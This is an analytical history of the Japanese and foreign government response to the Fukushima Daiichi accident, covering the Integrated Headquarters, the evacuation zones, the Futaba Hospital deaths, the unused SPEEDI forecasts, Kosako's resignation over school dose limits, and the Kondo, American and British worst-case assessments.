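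Yoshida died in July 2013, and a second dispute later arose over his testimony to the government committee. In May 2014 the *Asahi Shimbun*, having obtained a copy, reported that the 650 people had left the plant against his orders. The government published the testimony on 11 September 2014, and the newspaper retracted the article and apologised the same day. Yoshida had said that he expected people to take shelter somewhere safer near the plant, but that on reflection they had been right to go to Fukushima Daini. He had also firmly denied ever meaning to abandon the reactors. The retraction did not concern Kimura's reconstruction, which the newspaper had published earlier.

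The Diet commission's view fits this evidence best. Kan himself told a Diet committee in April and May 2011 that when he asked Shimizu directly, Shimizu denied planning a total withdrawal. Kan's refusal to allow one therefore probably did not keep anyone at the plant who would otherwise have left. But he was right to refuse, given the question his ministers put to him. Shimizu was mainly responsible for the mistake in that question, which he could have prevented by adding that the operators and repair crews would stay.

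### The Integrated Headquarters

Kan believed that TEPCO had wanted to leave, which convinced him that the government had to be inside the company. While waiting for Shimizu, he and his ministers discussed whether they had the legal power to set up a joint headquarters there. They settled on Article 20(3) of the emergency preparedness Act, which allowed the head of the government's emergency headquarters to give a nuclear operator any instructions he found necessary. They did not have to use it, because Shimizu agreed to Kan's proposal. The committee therefore regarded the Integrated Headquarters as the product of an agreement between the government and TEPCO. Kan could have ordered TEPCO to host such a body, but no law described one or gave it any powers.

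Kan became its head, with Kaieda and Shimizu as his deputies. The ministers could now watch the video link to the plant and question TEPCO's managers directly, without relying on NISA or Takekuro's phone calls. A repeat of the previous night would have been much less likely, because anyone who wondered whether Yoshida was leaving could have watched or asked him.

Even Kan's critics have found little fault with the new headquarters, which was the most useful thing he did in the crisis. But it was not set up until four days in. It needed no new law and no equipment that TEPCO did not already have, so Kan could have proposed it on the morning of 12 March, when Shimizu got back to Tokyo. He proposed it when he did because he had misunderstood what TEPCO was planning.

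The new headquarters' effect on the reactors is harder to judge. By the time it opened, the fuel in all three had melted and the last explosion was minutes away, so the better information came too late for the decisions in which it mattered most.

### Who should have been deciding

Emergency planners often argue that the lowest level capable of making a decision should make it. The people closest to an accident usually know the most about it and can act without asking anyone. Each added level brings delay and another chance to misunderstand, as happened with the message that passed from Yoshida through Muto and Shimizu to Kaieda. The Diet commission and the government committee applied a version of this principle when they said Kan should normally have left the reactors to TEPCO.

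Kan replied that this level had failed, and a good deal of evidence supports him. Besides misreading Unit 1's cooling, the site's staff lost most of a night because of a gap in their own organisation. At 17:12 on 11 March Yoshida told them to consider using fire engines to pump water into the reactors. The plans had not given this job to any of the 12 teams in the site's response centre, and according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* nobody took it on until about 02:00. No TEPCO employee there knew how to operate a fire engine, so the company had to ask a contractor's workers to do it, in high radiation and outside the terms of their contract.

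But Kan's argument also depends on his office being able to do better, and it did not notice any of these failures. Nobody in Tokyo asked which team was in charge of the fire engines, or whether Unit 3's operators had a tested replacement before they switched off its cooling. The office also knew less about the reactors than Yoshida, who was in charge at the plant. When it disagreed with him, it was probably right about Unit 2 and probably wrong about Unit 3, which is weak evidence that its judgment was better than his.

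The principle also refers to the lowest *capable* level, and the plant could not obtain batteries, compressors or extra fire engines quickly enough by itself. Military generator trucks reached the site at 21:28 on 11 March, but their connectors did not match TEPCO's. On 14 March Yoshida told Kan and Hosono that he needed pumps that could overcome the pressure in the reactor. Later that evening, while on the telephone to the prime minister's office, he arranged the loan of a fire engine from the American forces. A prime minister is well placed to help with this kind of problem because he can call on other companies, the military and foreign governments without needing to understand the reactor.

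Kan's group spent some of its time on supplies, but it mixed this work with suggestions about how to run the reactors and did not make clear which of its remarks were orders. TEPCO's people treated nearly all of them as orders. The Act gave Kan a way to instruct the company formally. If he had used it when he meant to give an order, and had said at other times that Yoshida was free to disagree, Yoshida could have kept to seawater at Unit 3 without deceiving anyone.

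Kan did something close to this later in the month. From 17 March, soldiers, Tokyo police and Tokyo firefighters were spraying water into the pools that held the plant's used fuel, and nobody was sure who was in charge. On 20 March Kan, as head of the emergency headquarters, ordered that the military settle the plans with the other agencies and TEPCO and direct the work at the site. Only someone with authority over all of these organisations could have made that decision, and it left the people at the site to decide how to spray the water.

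## Evacuation advice and the unused radiation forecasts

Kan's group had a better claim to decide on evacuation than on how to cool the reactors. The emergency declaration gave the prime minister the power to order people to leave, which nobody at TEPCO had. Between the evening of 11 March and the morning of 15 March, the government issued four orders for the area around Fukushima Daiichi, each covering a larger area than the last. Fukushima Prefecture had issued an order for a smaller area just before the first of these.

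### How the government chose the distances

The table follows the government committee's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of its final report.

| Time | Order | Who advised | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Evacuate within 2 km | Prefectural emergency staff | Earlier drills had covered this area |
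| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km; stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | Madarame, Hiraoka, TEPCO executives | Enough even if TEPCO vented |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | Madarame, Hiraoka | Pressure rising in Unit 1 and no venting yet |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | Madarame, Hiraoka and Takekuro had just met Kan | Explosion at Unit 1, cause unknown |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Madarame and his deputy, the day before | A large release might catch people on the road |

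Before the accident, the Nuclear Safety Commission's guide told authorities to prepare for emergencies within 8 to 10 km of a plant. On the first evening, the advisers chose a smaller radius of 3 km because an IAEA document recommended early precautions within that distance. They also worried that a wider order would cause traffic jams and trap the people living closest. Hiraoka added that evacuation drills assumed venting and covered 3 km, but the prefecture had just chosen 2 km because its drills covered that area. The difference had little effect because nearly everyone within 3 km had left by the time the national order came.

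Before dawn on 12 March, advisers said that a well-controlled venting would not require a larger evacuation zone. But TEPCO had not managed to vent, and the advisers said that clearing the whole area within 10 km would cover even a fairly serious accident. The 10 km evacuation order reached the limit of the plan, because nobody had prepared to evacuate people from farther away.

The reasons for 20 km are less clear. The ministers knew that something had exploded at Unit 1 but not what. One participant told the committee that they considered a wider zone because they could not rule out recriticality. In its final report, the committee dropped its earlier account, in which Madarame told Kan not to worry so much about recriticality, because others at the meeting agreed that he had not ruled it out. His vague answer may therefore have helped to widen the evacuation as well as delay Kan's approval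 of the seawater injection. The Government of Japan's *Response to the nuclear emergency*, a chapter of its 2011 report to the IAEA, gives another reason, which is that several reactors might get into trouble at once. Neither account includes a calculation that supports 20 km over 15 or 25.

On 15 March the ministers considered evacuating everyone within 30 km. They expected this to add about 150,000 evacuees and take several days, during which a large release could come at any moment, so they told people to stay indoors. The Government of Japan later used census figures to put the population between 20 and 30 km at about 62,400. The ministers may have counted whole towns or had the wrong number. Their higher figure made evacuation look harder than it probably was.

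The circles were a reasonable response to not knowing what the reactors would do next. Their main drawback was that the government drew a new one every time the news got worse, which forced many people to move again.

### People who moved several times

Most towns learned of the orders from television. According to the committee's interim report, Namie received the 10 km order on the morning of 12 March and sent people to districts farther inland, some of which were between 10 and 20 km from the plant. The 20 km order that evening forced people in the districts within that distance to move again. On 15 March the mayor decided to take everyone to the city of Nihonmatsu.

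Tomioka's residents evacuated to the village of Kawauchi. On the night of 14 March, Tomioka's mayor used a satellite phone to ask a senior NISA official whether they should go farther. The official told him that 20 km was already cautious and no further evacuation was necessary. The mayor passed this on to the evacuees and the villagers. The next morning the government told nearly the whole village to stay indoors, a decision made at a meeting the official had not attended. On 16 March both communities left for Koriyama.

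The order to stay indoors lasted until 22 April, more than five weeks, although the Nuclear Safety Commission's guidelines did not provide for long periods of sheltering. Because of the order, shops and banks closed and fewer trucks came, even in parts of Iwaki that it did not cover. On 25 March Edano acknowledged that daily life in the zone had become difficult, and the government began encouraging people to leave voluntarily.

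### The patients of Futaba Hospital

The worst harm that the committee traced in detail was to patients at Futaba Hospital in Okuma. At about 14:00 on 12 March, five buses left with 209 patients who could walk and all the staff except the director. About 130 patients, many of them bedridden, stayed behind, as did 98 residents of an affiliated care home and two of its staff. The town assumed that the buses had taken everyone from the hospital and did not check.

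An army transport unit set out that afternoon to help with the evacuation but could not find the Off-site Center, and it turned back after hearing about the explosion at Unit 1. The unit reached the hospital at about 04:00 on 14 March and took the 98 care-home residents and 34 patients. Police had told the prefecture's emergency center that many of the patients were bedridden, but the people arranging transport there did not hear this. They had chosen a high school in Iwaki as the shelter. After a stop for radiation checks and a long detour, the vehicles arrived at about 20:00. The school at first refused to take patients without doctors. Unloading began only at 21:35, about 11 hours after the vehicles had left the hospital, and by then eight of the 30 hospital patients on board were dead.

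While they were travelling, another prefectural office had found places for 82 people at four hospitals. It told the school but not the emergency center.

Two army medical units reached the hospital separately on 15 March and took 54 patients between them. The second unit did not know that 35 more patients were in another building and reported that the rescue was complete. A third group collected those 35 early on 16 March.

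| Futaba Hospital patients | Confirmed dead |
|---|---|
| Still at the hospital, 13 and 14 March | 4 |
| On arrival in Iwaki, 14 March | 8 |
| Among the 54 taken on 15 March | 2 |
| Among the last 35 | 5 |
| Total | 19 |

One other patient left the hospital and went missing. The total covers only Futaba Hospital, and the committee gives no death toll for the care-home residents or for the six other hospitals it lists in the zone. Some of the patients had terminal cancer and might have died that week anyway, but a long journey without proper medical care was dangerous for all of them. In 2011 the Government of Japan told the IAEA that the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km had been completed "without delay".

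Better advice about the reactors would not have saved these patients, because they needed ambulances, doctors and a hospital willing to take them. The people who set the evacuation radius left these arrangements to officials who could barely communicate with one another.

### How SPEEDI makes a dose map

SPEEDI, the government's system for forecasting where radioactive material would travel, needs data on the weather, the terrain, and how much material the plant is releasing. It calculates how the wind will carry the material over the terrain, then maps its concentration in the air and the radiation dose people would receive.

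For a steady release of a given mix of materials, the calculation has a simple form:

dose rate at a place = *Q* × *u*

Here *Q* is the amount released per hour and *u* is the dose rate that one unit of release would cause at that place. The weather and terrain determine *u*, but estimating *Q* requires data from the plant.

TEPCO's computers were supposed to send reactor data to another government system, which would estimate *Q* and pass it to SPEEDI. The committee found that a relay device in this chain lost power at 14:47 on 11 March, a minute after the earthquake. Workers had tried to connect the device to a back-up battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job.

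A longer cable would not have helped for long. The battery might have lasted only about two hours, and the government's data line failed that afternoon anyway. The fuel in Unit 1 did not begin to melt until about 18:50, and by then most of the plant's own instruments had failed too.

The operators followed the guidelines for this situation and set *Q* to 1 becquerel per hour, a tiny amount of radioactivity. The resulting map could show which way the material would go and which places would get more of it, but not whether anyone was in danger. To take an invented example, if *u* were eight times as high on one road as on another, the dose on the first road would be eight times as high whatever the value of *Q*.

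This comparison works only for the period that a map covers. Releases at Fukushima varied from hour to hour while the wind changed, so calculating the total dose meant multiplying each hour's map by the amount released that hour and adding the results. Without those amounts, SPEEDI could show where a release at 15:00 would go, but not whether the town it reached would receive a higher total dose than one that was downwind that morning.

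### Where the forecasts went

The science ministry was responsible for SPEEDI, and the Nuclear Safety Technology Center ran it. The center switched it to emergency mode at 16:49 on 11 March and then produced hourly forecasts. The forecasts went to the science ministry, NISA's response centre and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and by fax or email to the Off-site Center and the prefecture. The prefecture's monitoring staff used an early forecast to plan where to take measurements. According to the interim report, nobody thought of publishing the forecasts, and the other recipients did not use them to plan the evacuation, because the maps did not show actual doses.

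NISA and the science ministry also ran SPEEDI with their own guesses about the release, NISA 45 times by 15 March and the ministry 38 times by 16 March. At about 01:30 on 12 March, NISA sent one of its results to the prime minister's office with a note that it was unreliable because the release data were assumed. Cabinet staff in the basement, a few floors from the people choosing the evacuation zones, treated it as background material, and neither they nor NISA reported it to Kan. Madarame, whose commission was receiving the hourly forecasts, was with the people choosing the zones for much of this time.

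At a meeting on 16 March, Edano assigned the science ministry to collect radiation measurements and the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate them. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI. The science ministry decided afterwards that the commission should now run SPEEDI and publish the results. It told the commission this orally and sent over two operators. The commission thought it had been given easier access to the system, not responsibility for it.

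The commission estimated the missing *Q* by dividing radiation levels measured on the ground by the levels that SPEEDI gave for a unit release. It began this work on 17 March and produced a dose map on 23 March, which it published that evening. The map showed that small children in some places outside the evacuation zone could have received high doses to the thyroid. Because the estimate assumed that people had been outdoors all day, Kan and his experts decided to have children checked rather than widen the zone at once. Officials tested children in three municipalities in late March and found none above the screening level.

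The earlier forecasts were still unpublished in mid-April. By then officials had almost agreed to release the unit-release maps to people who formally asked for them, but to withhold the maps based on guesses for fear of confusing the public. On 25 April Edano told them to publish everything, and they finished by 3 May, more than seven weeks after the first run.

Many people suspected a cover-up. Hiroshi Kanno, a resident of Iitate, told the Asahi Shimbun, in *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* (2011), that the government had hidden the data to avoid responsibility. The Japan Times editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) complained that the science ministry's own inquiry could not establish whether officials had discussed releasing the forecasts for use in the evacuation. The evidence for deliberate concealment in the first days is weak. The committee withdrew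 its most damaging detail, that someone at a ministry meeting on 15 March had warned of "unnecessary confusion", because others at the meeting disputed it. But by April officials were knowingly withholding some results out of a similar concern about confusion.

### Whether SPEEDI could have guided the evacuation

The government committee held that the unit-release forecasts could have helped people decide when to leave and in which direction. The Diet commission doubted this and wanted better radiation monitoring instead. Accounts of the independent commission's view conflict. Chino writes in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) that it agreed with the government committee.

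The forecasts at the time of each order show why they could disagree.

| Order | Forecast direction of the material |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | Out to sea until morning |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Out to sea until noon; inland or along the coast during the afternoon |
| 12 March, 18:25 | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Southwest, then west to northwest from 13:00 until about 02:00 |

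On the first night, a minister looking at SPEEDI might have concluded that nobody needed to move. That would have been dangerous, because the hourly forecasts initially reached only two hours ahead and the wind could change before an evacuation was over. The Diet commission was right about the 3 km and 10 km orders, which were better made without the forecasts.

The forecasts became more useful on the afternoon of 12 March. Chino, who worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, compared them with monitoring-post readings that the prefecture published in 2012. At 13:42 NISA received a forecast it had requested for the venting of Unit 1, which showed the gas going northwest. At 15:00 the radiation level at a post 5.6 km northwest of the plant reached 1,590 microsieverts an hour. People were still leaving the 10 km zone at the time, and officials could have used the forecast to decide whom to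 move or shelter first.

The strongest evidence that SPEEDI could have helped comes from 15 March. At 02:32 the Off-site Center received a 24-hour forecast that showed radioactive material moving south until late morning and northwest in the evening. At 06:51, soon after the explosion at the plant, NISA received another that showed heavy contamination to the northwest. That was four hours before the order to stay indoors and about eight hours before people left Namie and Minamisoma at around 15:00. Those departures worried the committee most, because it thought the people probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

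Kazushige Takahashi evacuated with his family from Namie to Tsushima, a district in the northwest of the town. He told the Asahi Shimbun that people there cooked outdoors and children played outside because everyone was thinking about their distance from the plant. Yoshinobu and Chieko Hayashi drove from Minamisoma to her brother's home in Iitate because they thought it was the safest place. The evacuees there learned from news reports five or six days later that the radiation was high.

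The science ministry did use a forecast that day. According to Chino, the ministry later reported that SPEEDI had enabled it to send a monitoring team straight to the contaminated area in the northwest. Between 20:40 and 20:50 the team measured up to 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. At that rate, someone outdoors would reach 10 millisieverts, the government's threshold for sheltering, in about 30 hours. The forecast was evidently accurate enough to guide the monitoring team, but nobody used it to warn the people already in the area.

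A warning would have had practical limits. People leaving Minamisoma had three main routes. One passed very close to the plant, and they believed the tsunami had badly damaged another, so many took the road through Iitate. The best advice for them would probably have been to leave in the morning or stay indoors until the wind turned in the early hours of 16 March. Chino found that forecasts of when radioactive material would move were typically off by an hour or two, sometimes three, which is accurate enough for that advice. The forecasts were much less accurate on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when there was hardly any wind and radiation rose slightly in several directions at once.

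Better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem, partly because a measurement cannot warn anyone before the radioactive material arrives. The tsunami washed away four of the prefecture's monitoring posts, and the communications failure cut off nearly all the others, according to Hiromi Yamazawa, Hideki Kimura and colleagues (2016), in *Sheltering or Evacuation*. Many posts kept recording, but nobody could read their data until later. Teams in cars found raised radiation to the northwest on the morning of 12 March, but NISA did not publish all the early readings until 3 June.

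Officials were slow to act even when they had good measurements. By 18 March the Nuclear Safety Commission had identified high doses beyond 30 km, but two days later it decided that the doses would fall and the zones could stay as they were. The government did not designate Iitate for evacuation until 22 April, and it gave people there about a month to leave. Publishing the SPEEDI maps would have helped people who wanted to decide for themselves, but it might not have changed what the government did.

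### The later decision not to use it

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA, agreed with the Diet commission. In October 2014 it decided that officials should not use SPEEDI results to make evacuation decisions. Its guidelines provide for precautions within about 5 km of the plant before any release, based on the plant's condition. Farther out, to about 30 km, they rely largely on radiation measured once a release has begun.

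The Meteorological Society of Japan objected to the new rules. Its president, Toshiki Iwasaki, argued in Yamazawa and colleagues that a unit-release forecast can work like a typhoon warning. Forecasters would mark out a generous area and accept some false alarms, because people need to know about danger before it reaches them. Iwasaki went too far in writing that this method would never fail to raise an alarm, since it can fail if the wind forecast is wrong, as it was on the calm mornings. But he was right that the rules gave up the only source of advance warning about where a release would go.

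The 5 km rule works well for the first night at Fukushima, when the condition of the reactors was the best reason to move people and SPEEDI's forecasts could only have weakened the case for evacuation. It would not have helped someone in Minamisoma decide on 15 March whether to leave.

### Whether to pass on a forecast without its main input

NISA correctly warned that its forecast was unreliable, but did not say which parts were. The amount of radiation was a guess, but the direction it would travel depended on the weather forecast, which officials had. A mayor choosing between two roads mostly needed to know the direction, though a minister could not decide how large to make the zone without the amount.

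Officials had some reason to be cautious. On 15 March the science ministry's leaders saw a run that assumed the reactors had released all their radioactive material at once. It showed a highly radioactive cloud passing over northeastern Japan, and publishing that map without a careful explanation could have sent people fleeing from places that were safe. By then NISA and the science ministry had made dozens of runs with different assumptions. Sending them all to Kan would have given him conflicting maps, so somebody had to choose one and explain it.

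On the morning of 15 March, an adviser could have given a short explanation: "We don't know how much is coming out. Whatever comes out this afternoon will probably go northwest, so people there should stay indoors and nobody should travel that way until the wind changes." The adviser could also have said how far off the forecast's timing might be.

Withholding the forecast would have made more sense if the ministers had had something better to use. But the circular evacuation zone around the plant didn't account for the size of the release either, and it also ignored the wind.

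## Outside advisers and foreign governments

Nobody showed Kan the SPEEDI forecasts in the first days, but he already thought officials told him things late and explained them badly. According to the government committee's final report, in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, this was why he began appointing his own advisers on 16 March. Britain and the United States also needed advice, because they had to decide whether to tell their citizens in Japan to leave.

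### New people in existing jobs

Masaya Yasui took over NISA's place in the meetings on the fifth floor on 13 March, and everyone there knew what he was for.

Misunderstandings continued after Yasui arrived. Before dawn on 15 March, the ministers called him in to discuss what they took to be TEPCO's request to abandon the plant. Terasaka, the head of Yasui's agency, had spoken to Shimizu and understood that TEPCO wanted to withdraw only some of the workers. Nobody at the meeting seems to have passed this on.

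By about 15 March Kan and Edano had also decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission's secretariat needed help. They chose Kenkichi Hirose, a professor who had earlier run both NISA and the secretariat. He started on 28 March, along with several technical advisers, and worked on three tasks the commission was struggling with: the new evacuation areas, a plan for better radiation monitoring and an estimate of how much radioactive material the plant had released. Hirose had been advising METI informally since about 13 March, but the government took two weeks to give him a post.

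### Kosako's team

Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo, was the first adviser Kan appointed for himself. Kan made him a special adviser to the cabinet on 16 March and had given five other people the same title by 29 March. Kosako and Seiki Soramoto, a member of parliament from Kan's party, formed an unofficial advisory team. They worked from the offices of the Atomic Energy Commission, which helps set nuclear policy and is separate from Madarame's Nuclear Safety Commission.

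The team collected plant data and radiation measurements from the emergency headquarters and looked for problems it thought the ministries had missed. It made about 60 recommendations between 16 March and 2 April. Kosako's job was to advise the prime minister, but the team sent its recommendations to the responsible agencies through Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Tetsuro Fukuyama and his secretary.

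The committee's interim report, in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, describes some confusion among the agencies about how to treat these recommendations, because nobody had defined Kosako's legal relationship to the agencies. An official who received a recommendation could not easily tell whether it was a professor's opinion or something the prime minister wanted done. TEPCO's staff had the same trouble with telephone calls from the fifth floor. The team could have given its ideas to Kan or to Madarame's commission and let them decide which to turn into instructions. This would have taken longer, but the agencies would have known what they had to do.

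### The limit for schools

Kosako announced his resignation on 29 April, mainly over how much radiation schoolchildren could receive. On 11 April the government had chosen 20 millisieverts a year as the dose above which people outside the 20 km zone would have to move. Eight days later it used the same figure to decide which schools could reopen, according to Callen and Homma's *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*. A school could therefore reopen where the dose was just below the level that would have required residents to move.

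Officials converted the yearly dose into a reading that a school could check on its playground, 3.8 microsieverts an hour. A child who stayed outdoors at that level all year would receive about 33 millisieverts, so the conversion works only if children spend much of their time indoors. For example, with eight hours a day outside and 16 in a building that blocks 60% of the radiation:

3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 millisieverts

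Kosako's resignation statement appears in English in *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso’s Resignation* (2012). He argued that officials had applied a standard meant for a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, to children attending school normally. He wanted a limit of about 1 millisievert a year, or 5 in exceptional cases. He could accept 10 for a few months if the government warned people and took special measures. He noted that very few of Japan's 84,000 radiation workers received 20 millisieverts in a year.

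His objection carried weight partly because he had often taken the government's side. From 2003 he had testified for the state against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognise more of their illnesses as caused by radiation. He also did not want the strictest limit in every case. He complained that ministries had used guidelines 40 to 50 years old to set the limit for emergency workers at 250 millisieverts, although in January a government panel had recommended 500 or 1,000. The ministries had then begun discussing 500. In both cases he thought officials were choosing limits to suit the immediate situation.

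In his statement, Kosako barely addressed a practical problem the government faced. By the same conversion, a limit of 1 millisievert a year means a playground reading of 0.19 microsieverts an hour, which many schools in Fukushima probably could not have met without first removing contaminated soil. But this was a reason to clean the playgrounds or to set a temporary limit and explain it, as he had suggested.

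"There is no point for me to be here," he said, according to Time. The government later lowered the limit for schools to 1 millisievert. By the day he resigned, 34,000 people and 800 groups had signed a petition against the higher figure, so he was only one source of pressure. Still, he probably influenced the limit more by resigning than he had in the job.

### Kondo's worst case

Kan also asked Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to find out how bad the accident could become. Kondo and other experts delivered a 20-page study on 25 March after three days of work.

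Their scenario began with another explosion at Unit 1, which would drive workers off the site. The plant's used-fuel pools would then lose their cooling. Unit 4's pool was the most worrying because it held 1,535 fuel assemblies, about as many as two reactors use. A fire there could cause extensive contamination out to 50 to 70 km, according to Law in Action's *Devil’s Idea for Tokyo’s End*. If the other pools followed and the wind blew towards Tokyo, the damage would reach much farther. According to The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke report's worst scenario* (2012), the government might have to clear some areas permanently as far as 170 km from the plant, and help people who chose to leave areas as far as 250 km away, including central Tokyo.

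Only a small group of senior officials saw the study. Government sources told Kyodo News that these officials decided to treat it as Kondo's personal document so that they could deny it existed, a report repeated in Common Dreams' *Japanese Govt Kept Secret Worst Case Scenario Post Fukushima* (2012). *Mainichi Shimbun* revealed the study's outline in December 2011. Hosono said the government had feared alarming people too much. Kondo also defended the secrecy in Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*, saying the authorities would have had up to a week or two to widen the evacuation zone if the scenario had begun to unfold.

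There was a fair case for not publishing the study in March, because many people in Tokyo might have fled from something Kondo did not expect to happen. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), he called the scenario "total fiction" and said he had used it to work out how to stop the accident from getting that bad. But Kan's office could have confidentially told a few of the officials who would have had to organise an evacuation. They apparently did not know about the study. Nobody had planned an evacuation even beyond 10 km, and a week or two is very little time to move millions of people without preparation. Filing the study as a private paper also made it harder to check later what the government had known.

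The study came too late for most of Kan's decisions about the reactors. Ten days earlier, he had refused to let TEPCO leave because he feared something like this chain of events, and soldiers and firefighters had been spraying water into the pools since 17 March. The study could still help people decide which remaining dangers to deal with first, which was the use Kondo described.

### The American advice

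On 17 March the American embassy in Tokyo told US citizens within 80 km (50 miles) of the plant to leave. That area was 16 times the size of Japan's 20 km evacuation zone.

Unit 4's fuel pool was a large part of the reason. The Unit 4 reactor contained no fuel, so when hydrogen exploded in its building on 15 March, overheated fuel in the pool seemed the obvious source. Gregory Jaczko, the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told a congressional hearing on 16 March that he believed the pool had no water left. If he was right, the fuel could catch fire inside a wrecked building, with no containment vessel around it.

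He was wrong. The pool still had water in it, and the hydrogen had come from Unit 3. But the mistake was easy to make, and it persisted. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also stated that the Unit 4 pool had overheated, in *HM Chief Inspector's Interim Fukushima Report*. In the matching sentence of its final report, it named only Units 1 to 3.

The American advice nevertheless suited some of the people it covered. On the day the embassy issued it, a monitoring team measured 170 microsieverts an hour about 30 km northwest of the plant. The village of Iitate lay in that direction, mostly outside the Japanese zones but well inside the American one. Americans living there had official advice to leave on 17 March, but the Japanese government did not designate the village for evacuation until 22 April. The Americans had not predicted which way the contamination would go, but their circular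 zone was large enough to include it.

An 80 km radius would have been much harder for Japan to use than for the US embassy, which was advising a fairly small number of people, most of whom could go elsewhere. Japan's ministers had already rejected a 30 km evacuation as too slow, and extending it to 80 km would have meant moving many more hospital patients. A Japanese resident 50 km from the plant could not tell from the two sets of advice whether the Americans knew something alarming or just found it easier to be cautious.

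American radiation measurements were more useful to Japan than the American evacuation radius. US aircraft surveyed the radiation from 17 to 19 March, and Japan received the data on 20 March, according to Callen and Homma. The same day, the Nuclear Safety Commission decided not to change the evacuation zones. On 30 March the IAEA told Japanese officials that radiation more than 30 km from the plant exceeded its criterion for evacuation, but the government took another three weeks to designate Iitate for evacuation. Kosako said in his resignation statement that an IAEA team had held four briefings on the accident and that the foreign ministry had not told the cabinet about them.

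### The British worst cases

The British government asked the narrower question of whether its citizens needed to leave Tokyo. Sir John Beddington, its chief scientific adviser, put this to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of officials and outside experts that he chaired. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013), a message to a system safety mailing list, reproduces the minutes of two SAGE meetings.

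SAGE met on 13 March with people from the National Nuclear Laboratory, the Met Office and the health and safety agencies. They were getting no information directly from the Japanese authorities and did not know how well the cooling was working, so they assumed it would fail. They then estimated what radioactive material would be released and asked where the weather could carry it.

In their "reasonable worst case", pressure would break open a reactor vessel and molten fuel would fall onto the concrete below. An explosion would then throw radioactive material up to 500 metres into the air. They also assumed the least favourable weather, with wind blowing towards Tokyo and rain bringing the material down on the city. Even then, they expected very little of it to reach Tokyo, about 250 km away, and thought people there could protect themselves by staying indoors while it passed. They unanimously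 advised that Britons did not need to leave.

The Cabinet Office wanted a more pessimistic scenario. At its next meeting, SAGE assumed releases from all three damaged reactors and from ponds containing the equivalent of six more cores. It admitted it did not know exactly what was in the ponds, but its advice about Tokyo stayed the same.

This approach was sensible with so little information, because the answer did not depend on knowing the condition of the reactors. Critics still thought it had failed. *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011) reported that Beddington briefed the cabinet on his worst case on 15 March and that events had overtaken it within a day, which delayed the advice to leave. The criticism is stronger for the area near the plant than for Tokyo, because SAGE had said that a zone of 20 to 30 km should normally be enough, but Britain had adopted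 80 km by 18 March.

Beddington explained the change to Britons in Tokyo that day in a telephone briefing. According to notes in Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, he was worried that the Unit 4 pond would dry out, and American scientists had agreed with him about the 80 km zone. The two governments' agreement was weaker evidence for that distance than two independent judgments would have been, because they had discussed it with each other and were both worried about the same pond.

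Beddington's message about Tokyo was muddled. The Foreign Office had begun advising people to "consider leaving" the city. He first attributed this advice to the ponds and the worst-case study, then said the reason was disruption to transport and supplies, not radiation. He said that France shared the British conclusions, but when asked why French advice was different, he said it was not based on science. The Foundation for Science and Technology's (2011) summary of a meeting two months later lists only the United States and Britain as agreeing that the risk to Tokyo was minimal.

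Beddington also sounded more certain than his own experts. SAGE had expected a little radioactive material to reach Tokyo in its worst case. *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011), a report of a later talk in the British business magazine BCCJ Acumen, quotes him describing that assessment as "absolutely no possibility of radioactivity on the streets of Tokyo". At the March briefing he said any trouble with tap water would come from broken sewage pipes, not radiation. Five days later Tokyo's government warned parents not to give tap water to infants because it contained radioactive iodine.

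The amounts were small, and his main advice, that people did not need to leave Tokyo because of radiation, held up. But he could have added that some radioactive material might arrive. A later message in *JB's advice about Fukushima* argued that people lost trust in SAGE because it did not state its uncertainty clearly and then had to revise its worst case.

Beddington let worried people question him directly, and the government published SAGE's minutes. It also released 30 scientific papers to the *Guardian* but withheld many others to protect international relations, according to domain-b's *UK was set for 'worst case scenario' at Fukushima* (2011). A Briton in Tokyo could find out what the worst case was and why the experts thought it tolerable, whereas Kan's government had its own worst case by 25 March and did not tell the public about it.

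### Why the advice differed

Kyle Cleveland of Temple University Japan used interviews and American government documents to study how governments and nuclear experts judged the risk. According to the summary of his account in The Japan Times' *Lessons of Fukushima* (2014), different people had different information and also drew different conclusions from it. The British and Japanese worst cases also differed because the people who wrote them were answering different questions.

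| Who and when | What they assumed | What they advised or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, 13 March | One reactor breaks open; wind and rain carry material to Tokyo | No need to leave Tokyo |
| SAGE, next meeting | Three reactors and the ponds release material | No need to leave Tokyo; stay indoors if a plume arrives |
| United States, 17 March | The Unit 4 pool may be dry | Leave if within 80 km |
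| Britain, by 18 March | The Unit 4 pool may dry out | Leave if within 80 km; consider leaving Tokyo |
| Kondo, 25 March | Workers leave; fuel in several pools melts; wind blows towards Tokyo | Permanent evacuation as far as 170 km; help for people leaving areas as far as 250 km |

SAGE and Kondo could both be right about Tokyo, although they seem to contradict each other. SAGE was mainly concerned with the dose people would receive while radioactive material passed overhead, which Beddington expected to take no more than 48 hours. Kondo was asking where people could keep living afterwards. Someone in Tokyo could have stayed safely indoors for two days and then faced a hard decision about whether to raise children there.

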